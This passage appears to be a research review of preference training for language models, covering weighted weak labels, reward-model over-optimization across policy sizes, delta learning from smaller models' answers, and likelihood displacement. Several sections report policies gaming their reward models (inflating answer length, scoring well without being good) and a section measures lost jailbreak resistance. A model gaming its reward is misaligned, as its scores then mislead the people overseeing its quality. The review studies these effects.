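For the Qwen students, the lead of weighted weak labels over human labels on HH-RLHF shrinks steadily with student size, from 9.9 points to 1.8. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, it falls from 8.5 points to 1.8. For the OPT students, the lead follows no clear pattern on HH-RLHF. On TL;DR, it is about 6 points at the two smaller sizes and disappears at the two larger ones.

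Afzali and colleagues suggest that stronger students leave less room for improvement. That seems doubtful for Qwen, because among the students trained on human labels, the larger ones improved more over their SFT versions. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) points to another explanation. The study trained models on only the easiest pairs in a preference dataset, and the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B one. If larger students can learn from harder pairs, they benefit less when those pairs are given less weight.

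### Do weak labels really beat human ones?

The human labels in HH-RLHF are a weak standard for comparison. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the data, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labeled it only about 63% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that the dataset contains far more near-identical answers than comparable datasets do. In one pair, both answers read "You're welcome", and the weighting method gives that pair a weight of 0.03.

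Noise like this also makes the annotator look worse than it is. If a quarter of the human labels were wrong at random, an annotator that agreed with 65% of them would be right 80% of the time ($0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25=0.65$). It would then be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, which is possible because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples. *RLTHF* (2025) offers some support. It trained a reward model on all the human labels, then flipped the quarter of HH-RLHF labels that the model's scores contradicted. DPO did better on balance with the flipped labels than with the originals, which suggests that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled.

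But the weighted students also had the advantage of the weights themselves. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compared subsets of 5,000 pairs and got better results from DPO on pairs with a large difference in score, though it argues that close pairs are still useful with suitable training. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped 10–30% of the labels in a dataset, then used a method that learns a weight for each pair during training. The resulting model beat one trained with plain DPO on the clean labels. A weighted method can therefore outperform an unweighted one even when its labels are known to be worse.

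An experiment that kept the annotator's weights but restored the human labels would settle this, but Afzali and colleagues did not run it. Tao and Li made the closest comparison. They trained one student on the pairs where OPT-125M agreed with the human labels, and another on a random set of the same size with human labels. The first scored 4.78 and the second 4.57. Because both sets had the human labels, the difference comes purely from which pairs were in each set. It is as large as the original gap between weak and human labels, but small compared with the variation between splits, so it is only a hint.

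Success was measured as improvement over the SFT model, which also differed between the groups because each had trained on the answers that its own labels marked as chosen. A worse SFT model would make the later improvement look bigger. Two checks suggest that this doesn't fully explain the weighted students' advantage. In direct comparisons between 7B students, the weighted student's answer scored higher under the reward model than the human-labeled student's on more than half the prompts in all four datasets. The weighted students also led by about four points on average with GPT-4 as judge.

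Each result comes from a single training run, and the checks can't fix that. OPT-1.3B trained on human labels scores 71.5% on HH-RLHF in one of the paper's tables and 64.4% in another, and Qwen2.5-7B scores 71.1% and 61.8%. The weighted OPT-1.3B student scored 69.9%, so whether it did better than the model trained on human labels depends on which table is used. The paper's most quotable claim, that using 20% of the human labels works better than using all of them, rests on a difference of 0.6 percentage points (70.3% against 69.7%).

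The comparison with unweighted weak labels also has a weakness, because the annotators differed as well as the weighting. Afzali and colleagues' version of Tao and Li's annotator agreed with only 52.1% of the human labels on HH-RLHF, far below the 60.6% that Tao and Li reported. Still, weighting did better across many datasets, losses and judges, so it very probably helps. It remains unproven that weak labels are better than human ones, pair for pair.

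### Why the most accurate annotator need not be the best

The tie between OPT-125M and much larger annotators is less odd in light of a theoretical result. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a student that can represent only some patterns. It reproduces the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest. Write $e$ for the supervisor's error, $e_{\parallel}$ for the part the student can represent and $e_{\perp}$ for the part it can't. Then

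$$\text{supervisor's error} = \lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A+\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels. Take one supervisor whose squared error of 5 splits into 4 and 1, and another whose squared error of 9 splits into 1 and 8. The second is much less accurate, but it adds only 1 to the student's error, against 4 for the first. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average error is 5 in both of two cases while the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

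The supervisors' predictions alone don't show how their errors split. Li and Cai construct two situations in which two supervisors make identical predictions on every input, yet the best mixture gives more weight to the first supervisor in one situation and to the second in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels, and the number needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student.

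The proofs assume squared error and a student whose predictions are linear in its training labels. A language model trained with DPO does not meet the linearity assumption, and the experiments use only synthetic data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly and 0.34 when they had structure. Razin and colleagues found something similar with a real language model. A reward model that ranked all answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores was a worse teacher for Pythia-2.8B than less accurate reward models.

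### Choosing which labels to believe

The weights in Afzali and colleagues' method depend on the annotator knowing when it is unsure. *Trust Functions*, whose small network rates labels from the weak teacher's internal activations, shows that a model's stated probabilities can be a poor guide to this. The authors also ran the control that is missing for preference data, on chess puzzles. Qwen3-0.6B supplied the moves and Qwen3-14B was the student:

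| Training puzzles and labels | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 38.1 |
| Puzzles where the teacher was most confident, weak labels | 37.5 |
| Puzzles chosen by the trust network, weak labels | 44.1 |
| The same chosen puzzles, correct labels | 43.6 |
| Correct labels, without trust selection | 39.9 |

The choice of puzzles made a large difference, but correcting their labels made almost none, since about 95% were already right. The trust network tended to choose easy puzzles, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty. This recovered most of the gain for a 1.7B student, but the 14B student did worse than with ordinary random puzzles. Picking easy examples therefore explains the benefit only for small students, and the trust network must be detecting something else that helps large ones.

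Applying this to preference pairs would not be straightforward. The network needs correctly labeled examples, and for chat answers the nearest substitute is the same noisy human labeling. The network also transferred well from one multiple-choice benchmark to others but poorly to a different kind of task.

Small preference annotators have a similar limit. In one experiment by Afzali and colleagues, a Qwen2.5-3B student wrote new answers throughout training and their 0.5B annotator labeled them. The student beat its SFT version on 55.1% of HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 85.3% when a ready-made reward model did the labeling. On TL;DR the figures were 46.2% and 66.9%, so there the weak annotator left the student worse than its SFT version. The ready-made reward model also had only about half a billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to their annotator's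 training data, a fixed set of answers that looked different from the student's new ones.

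## One reward model and policies of growing size

A reward model trained on a fixed set of answers may score new ones badly, as Afzali and colleagues' 0.5B annotator did. This matters in practice when developers train a newer, larger policy with an existing reward model. Several teams have held the reward model fixed and trained policies of different sizes on its scores. The larger policies usually finish with better answers but gain less from the training. The evidence is more mixed on whether they exploit the reward model's mistakes more than smaller policies do.

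### A model in place of human judges

A reward model only approximates what people want. A policy trained on its scores for long enough will learn to produce answers that score well without being good, such as needlessly long ones. Over-optimization is the stage when the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

Measuring this with human judges would have been very expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They treated this "gold" model's preferences as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained GPT-3 policies on a proxy's scores and tracked how the gold score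 changed.

They measured progress by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new and original answer probabilities. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score during reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gain rises, peaks and then falls. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $\ln d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their policies could move further before the gold score began to drop.

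Only a small part of the study varied the policy. Policies with 1.2B and 6B parameters were trained against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, and then against a 3B one. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. Gao and colleagues had thought it might also over-optimize much faster, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both sizes, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If the formula holds for both policies, an equal peak distance with a smaller gain means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are smaller by the same factor for the larger policy, so its curve is a flatter version of the smaller policy's. Gao and colleagues caution that two sizes may be too few to reveal a trend.

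### How much the larger policies gained

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared policies of 9B, about 32B and about 200B parameters on ordinary benchmarks. They trained their reward models on preference pairs and, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, on labels marking individual answers as right or wrong. With a 32B reward model, the average gain across MATH (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) was 4.4 points for the 9B policy and 1.9 for the 200B policy, with the 32B policy in between. The gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200B parameters, so the decline can't be due only to reward models being smaller than the policy.

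More recent data come from Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They wanted to show that their own reward models, called POLAR, were better than existing ones, and did not analyze policy size. But they trained both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B with the same seven reward models and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Subtracting the starting averages, 54.95 and 64.49, gives these gains in points:

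| Reward model | 7B policy | 32B policy |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 2.09 | 1.59 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 2.89 | 2.15 |
| WorldPM-72B | 3.88 | 2.66 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 5.40 | 4.06 |
| POLAR-7B | 5.95 | 5.98 |

The 32B policy did worse in six of the seven comparisons, but reward models far smaller than the policy still usually improved it. Some declines don't show in the averages. For example, InternLM2-Reward-7B lowered the 32B policy's score on knowledge tests from 71.07 to 64.99.

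### Less room to improve

A better policy has fewer mistakes left to correct, so it would gain less even from a perfect reward model. In the table, the 7B policy started about 45 points short of a perfect average and the 32B policy about 35.5 points short. If a reward model closed the same share of that gap for both, the 32B policy would gain 79% as much as the 7B policy. With the six reward models that helped the 32B policy less than the 7B policy, it gained 71% as much on average. Having less room to improve could therefore account for about three quarters of the difference in gains, or nearly all of it if the highest achievable average were 90 instead of 100.

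Lack of room to improve explains Hou and colleagues' results less well. Their 9B policy started at an average of about 32% on the three benchmarks. They don't report where the 200B policy started, but by the same reasoning, it would have had to start at about 71% to account for the whole decline. That would have been a very high score in 2024, so something else probably contributed. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model added noise to the training.

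Tuning could also have contributed, since a larger policy might have gained more with settings chosen for it. Dou and colleagues used the same learning rates for every policy, and Hou and colleagues kept their training strategy fixed. The same settings may not train two policies equally far. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 6B policy moved a shorter distance than the 1.2B one in the same number of steps.

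### Less informative comparisons

A larger policy may also receive a weaker signal from preference labels, because two good answers are often harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Suppose a smaller policy writes two answers whose true rewards differ by 1.1, and a larger policy writes two whose rewards differ by only 0.2. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers the better answer 75% of the time in the first pair and 55% of the time in the second.

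Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 50 in 100 labels of the first kind, but by only about 10 in 100 of the second, roughly the imbalance expected from 100 coin tosses. These numbers are invented. The example depends on the larger policy's answers differing less in quality, which may not be true on prompts that are still hard for it.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed a model to write 16 answers to each test prompt so that reward models could pick the best. They tried three finished chat models but rejected them because so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice revealed little about the reward model. They instead used Tülu 3 8B SFT, a weaker model that had not yet had preference training. The prompts were too easy for the stronger models, so harder prompts might also have solved the problem.

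Razin and colleagues proved that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives its answers similar scores. In one of their experiments, training on an imperfect reward model even improved a policy more than training on the true reward did during the first couple of epochs. Developers can avoid this slowdown by rescaling the scores. Hou and colleagues rescaled them so that the answers to each prompt had the same spread of scores. But when the answers are almost equally good, rescaling also magnifies the reward model's errors.

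POLAR-7B, the exception in the table, scored each of the policy's answers by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. A strong reference might keep the signal useful for a better policy. But it can't be the whole explanation, because POLAR-1.8B also used references and still improved the 32B policy less.

A third training run, like the strong ceiling in Burns and colleagues' experiments, would make it easier to tell whether the larger policy gains less because it has less room to improve or because of weak comparisons. Each policy would be trained again with correct judgments in place of the reward model's. If the larger policy still gained less, the reward model's errors could not be the cause. Neither Hou's team nor Dou's did this.

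### Whether larger policies exploit the reward model more

Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of over-optimization at both policy sizes, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Qwen2.5 policies of 7B, 14B and 32B answered medical questions, GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and three much stronger models served as a reference panel. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but the share of newly credited criteria that it rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

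Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters to write short stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a 4B judge picked one, and the policy trained on that choice with DPO. The gold standard was a 32B judge trained on Reddit votes. They tried two kinds of 4B judge, one that gave only its verdict and one that reasoned first.

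With the verdict-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The 8B policy peaked at 1,736 and the 4B policy at 1,488, which implies that the 8B policy would win about 81% of direct comparisons. These peaks don't show which policy gained more, because they don't account for each policy's starting point. With the reasoning judge, the 8B policy still reached the highest peak, but it did so at around step 130 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest were near their best when the recorded training ended at about step 460. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

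The reasoning judge was the more accurate of the two on a fixed set of story pairs, so its accuracy there did not predict this decline. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved the same distance, while Raychev and colleagues compared them by training step. The 8B policy may have moved faster, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Raychev and colleagues also ran each setting only once, and their gold standard was itself a Qwen3 model. Still, a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps could train a larger policy past its peak, even if the peak comes at the same distance as for a smaller one.

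*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite trend in models that answer questions about images. Larger policies exploited flawed rewards less, though they never stopped. A reward based only on outcomes still steered a 32B policy in the wrong direction. A reward that took the answer itself into account led to improvement on average at every size.

There is more agreement that a better reward model helps. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, in which one 7B policy was trained with reward models of 7B to 72B. The policy did best on Arena-Hard, after a correction for style, when trained with the largest reward model. It raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the 7B reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. Mathematics scores were also about 3% higher with the 72B model, but programming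 scores hardly differed. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, replacing the 4B verdict-only judge with a 14B one raised the 4B policy's peak from 1,488 to 1,719, almost level with the 8B policy trained by the smaller judge.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

A reward model can also become less accurate as the policy's answers change. When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it collected human comparisons in weekly batches. Before each round of tuning, it gathered new comparisons of answers written by the latest version of the chat model, so that the reward model would stay accurate on the kind of answers it was about to score.

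Gao and colleagues' formula gives an idea of what such refreshing is worth. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

Four rounds would add about $1.39\,\beta d$. This prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from separate rounds add up. It must eventually fail, because otherwise adding rounds would raise the score without limit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with small reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. The most robust procedure combined the preference data from every round and restarted the policy from its SFT version each time.

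Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can also suit one policy better than another from the start. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. They used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before this training. The table shows the reward models they trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. Ranges cover two runs.

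| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

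The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and were best at choosing among 16 answers the policy had already written. But training with them improved the policy much less than training with reward models built from the policy itself. Changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy did not remove the gap. The two starting models come from the same pre-trained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues had to stay within one family because PPO is harder to set up when the reward model and policy split text into tokens differently.

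Prompt mismatch also mattered. The Skywork prompts differ from those used in PPO, and a reward model trained only on the Skywork data did worse than one trained on the Tülu data, despite scoring higher on the benchmark.

It is not clear why a reward model can work well for selecting answers but poorly for training a policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built from, which might pull a policy towards another model's tendencies. Choosing among 16 finished answers limits the damage because the policy never changes, whereas in PPO the policy can keep moving towards whatever the reward model overrates.

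A shared origin is not always an advantage, however. Dou and colleagues' reward model Skywork-Reward-8B was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they also used as a policy. It raised the Llama policy's average by 1.86 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.09. Skywork-Reward-27B, built from Google's Gemma 2, raised the Llama policy's average by 2.08 points. The mismatch might have mattered less here because these policies, unlike Tülu 3 8B SFT, were finished chat models.

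## An 8B model trained on answers from smaller models

A policy trained with a reward model writes its own answers. In the main experiment by Geng and colleagues, the student instead trained directly on answers from smaller models. Their delta learning hypothesis, published in July 2025, is that some naturally occurring pairs meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the student can already write, so SFT on it hurts the student or at best doesn't help.
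2. Preference training on the pair still improves the student beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

The claim is only that such pairs exist, so one failed dataset would not refute it. A developer would find it more useful to know how often weak pairs improve a stronger model, and by how much.

### A pilot with old answers

The team began with UltraFeedback, the 2023 collection. They removed every answer from a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The best remaining generator, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1,091. The students were Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, rated 1,103, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rated 1,176. These are their averages over eight benchmarks:

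| Student | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO raised the 3B student's score by 1.2 points and the 8B student's by 0.6, while SFT lowered them by 3.8 and 7.8. The smaller gain and larger loss at 8B are what one would expect if weak pairs become less useful as students improve, but two sizes are thin evidence for a trend. Geng and colleagues report no repeated runs here, and more than half of the 8B student's gain came from one benchmark, IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions.

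In this pilot, only the answers came from weaker models. GPT-4 had scored them for the original dataset, so the annotator was far stronger than either student. The later experiments did not use GPT-4 as an annotator.

### Two controlled tests

For the first controlled test, the team defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 on average when a prompt asked for bold sections. They then trained it on answers with exact numbers of headings:

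| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

None of the answers in the DPO runs had more than three headings, yet the student ended up bolding nearly every word. It had learned to add more headings without limit. This strongly supports the hypothesis, but nobody would want the resulting answers. SFT can overshoot too. Training on answers with nine headings produced answers with 24.6.

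The second test used ordinary answer quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct answered 50,000 prompts. The 8B model was then trained to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

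A gain of 0.4 points could easily be noise. The 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs is better evidence, because both used the same answers and only the labels differed.

### Rebuilding the Tülu 3 data

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, and replaced all the answers. The generators came from the same family in each dataset, and the larger one's answer was always the chosen one. Scores are averages over eleven benchmarks:

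| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | several generators, up to 72B | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original data is best treated as a tie. For their best dataset, the team tried different training settings and amounts of data, ran the winning configuration with five random seeds, and reported the highest score. Tülu 3's developers had also picked the best of several seeds, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but luck probably raised both scores a little.

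Qwen 2.5 3B is also a borderline case of a weak generator. Its average was slightly above the student's, and it beat the student on seven of the eleven benchmarks. On MATH, for example, it scored 63.1 and the student 31.2. The student gained an average of 8.1 points on those seven benchmarks, which account for about 85% of its total gain. It also improved on all four benchmarks where the generator was weaker, but by only 2.6 points on average. Simple copying can't explain all of the gain on the first seven, because the student went from 12.2 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval, where the generator scored only 17.8.

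The smallest pair is a cleaner test because Qwen 2.5 1.5B beat the student only on MATH. Training the student to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to the 0.5B model's raised its scores on eight of the other ten benchmarks and lowered its two programming scores, by 2.5 and 1.7 points. The overall gain was a modest 2.1 points, but it came from the answers of a model that scored 11.4 points below the student.

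The best recipe, which pairs preferred answers from Qwen 3B with rejected answers from Qwen 1.5B, also worked with another student and another training method. It raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the preference data that OLMo's developers had used. The Tülu student reached 62.4 when trained with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't use a frozen reference model.

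Both of these students had been through SFT but not preference training. The pilot's 8B student, which gained only 0.6 points, was a finished chat model. The prompts and generators also differed, so the student's stage of training may not explain the difference in gains. Still, the 6.2-point gain is a poor guide to how much a finished model would gain from weak pairs.

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, as their main student. They built preference pairs from smaller models' answers to the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each pair ranked a larger model's answer above that of a smaller model from the same family. The student's average over four benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 73.3 with pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, to 74.7 with Qwen3 4B and 1.7B, and to 77.2 with DeepSeek-R1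 7B and 1.5B. All of the models that generated the answers scored below the student.

They report similar gains for Tülu 3 8B, but give it a starting MATH score of 78.2. Geng and colleagues measured 42.6 for Tülu 3's preference-trained model, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

Not every pair of smaller models helped. Training on answers from two ZeroSearch search agents, with 7B and 3B parameters, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. Other teams' results are also mixed. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports strong gains for reasoning models when the two generators differed much more in size. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) often found no gain or a loss with a single pair of generators.

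### Model size as a stand-in for quality

Labeling the larger model's answer as better costs nothing, but the label will be wrong for some prompts because the larger model is only better on average. Replacing these labels with GPT-4o's in the best dataset hardly changed the student's average score, but it raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 57.7 to 62.4 and lowered the score on MATH from 42.6 to 40.6.

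The student trained on GPT-4o's labels also did worse on AlpacaEval. Geng and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o favors long answers. That student wrote about 200 more characters per answer, which AlpacaEval's length correction penalizes.

The size rule also introduces a length difference, but here the rejected answers are longer. In the best dataset, chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777. With the 1.5B and 0.5B generators, the averages were 777 and 1,318, probably because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A student model could learn from such pairs to stop rambling without learning anything about the subject. In Tülu 3's original data, the two averages were nearly equal.

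Sun and colleagues checked the rule against correct answers. In all seven generator pairs, the larger model was right more often, but by only 6 to 8 percentage points on the mathematics questions. Most preference pairs couldn't be checked this way because both answers were right or both were wrong. Among the mathematics pairs with exactly one right answer, the size rule chose it about two-thirds of the time. All three mathematics datasets still improved the student, so either a small average advantage is enough or the other pairs contain useful differences in reasoning that checking only the final answer misses.

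### Twenty-one pairs of generators

To find out how large the quality gap needs to be, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. A dataset's quality gap is the difference between its two models' average scores.

The student, again Tülu-3-8B-SFT, gained more as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on this scale, but wider gaps brought no further improvement. The original Tülu 3 dataset fit the same curve, although it was built very differently. Its gap and that of the Qwen 3B over 1.5B dataset were both past the point where the curve levels off. This could explain why the two datasets did equally well even though GPT-4o gave their chosen answers average scores of 4.44 and 3.98, respectively.

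The 21 datasets provide less evidence than 21 independent datasets would, because all the gaps are differences between the same seven scores. The leveling-off point may also depend on the test. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on mathematics problems and found that a wider gap between generators made little difference to mathematics scores but kept improving science and programming scores.

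Geng and colleagues then examined the quality of the chosen answers, using the dataset from each chosen generator that had produced the best student. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the student, brought a smaller gain than their quality gap would predict. Once the generator was about as good as the student, further improvements in its answers added little. This comparison favored the large generators, because the 72B model's best dataset came from six possible pairings and the 3B model's from only two. The result is more convincing because the gains leveled off despite that advantage.

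SFT, by contrast, helped only when the generator was stronger than the student, and the benefit kept growing with the generator's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on answers from the 72B model did. The student had already been through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o, which may be why more SFT helped less.

### When both answers become less likely

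Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. Geng and colleagues noticed that the student's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training on these data.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two shifts, $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$. Suppose training halves the chosen answer's probability and cuts the rejected answer's to an eighth of its original value. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has then quadrupled. With $\beta=1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the student is now less likely to write the better answer.

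Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists about a dozen earlier papers on it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives part of the reason. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\beta(1-p)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)},\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\beta(1-p)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

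where $p=\sigma(\beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)])$ is the preference probability that the student currently assigns to the pair. Each derivative has an answer's probability in the denominator. If the rejected answer is ten times less likely than the chosen one, the loss is ten times as sensitive to a small change in its probability, so pushing the rejected answer down can come to dominate training.

The chosen answer can also become less likely if the two answers are alike, because the same change to the model affects both. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that links this effect, called displacement, to pairs of similar answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to another possible cause, interference between related answers in different pairs.

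The lost probability must shift to other answers, since a model's probabilities over all possible answers add up to 1. Geng and colleagues suggest that displacement is most harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then discourages good behavior. With two weak answers, the same process would mostly discourage writing the student should avoid anyway. If that is right, weak pairs have an advantage unrelated to cost.

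The paper's other results only partly support this explanation. The same 72B answers did no harm when the rejected answers came from the 7B model or smaller ones, so the quality of the chosen answers can't be the cause by itself. But preferring 32B answers to 14B answers did no harm either, although both generators were much stronger than the student. The paper also doesn't report whether the probabilities fell in the 19 datasets that helped. Another possible explanation is that the size rule mislabels more pairs when the generators are nearly equal.

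Excellent chosen answers can also fail when the student model initially assigns them a low probability. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) trained students on a teacher's correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems. DPO did worse than SFT for the students that initially assigned the lowest probability to the correct answers, such as Gemma 2 2B. A round of SFT before DPO is meant to fix this by making those answers more probable.

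### Jailbreaks

The eleven benchmarks in the main experiment don't measure safety, but Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests as well. Three measured whether the student refused unsafe requests, and its average there barely changed. The other three used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Higher scores mean more resistance:

| Preference data | Chosen and rejected generators' own resistance | Student's resistance | Student's gain on the eleven benchmarks |
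|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.1 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 and 66.8 | 89.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5 and 74.4 | 82.0 | 3.9 |
| Tülu 3's original data | – | 79.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 and 71.1 | 74.7 | 6.2 |

The dataset that helped the student most on the eleven benchmarks also reduced its resistance to jailbreaks the most. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the size rule labeled the less resistant model's answers as better. This can't fully explain the drop, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet training on that pair's answers still lowered the student's resistance by 8 points.

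They suspect the cause is Tülu 3's prompts, which all four datasets share and which may not bring out useful differences in safety. Another possibility is that the loss of resistance is tied to gains in general ability. Across all four datasets in the table, the more a dataset improved the student's general ability, the more resistance the student lost. With only four datasets this could be a coincidence, but a developer who judged the weak data by the main average alone would have picked the least safe model.

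### Whether the chosen answers set the limit

In August 2025, a month after the delta learning paper, Pan and colleagues published results that seem to contradict it. They also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, and concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers matters much less.

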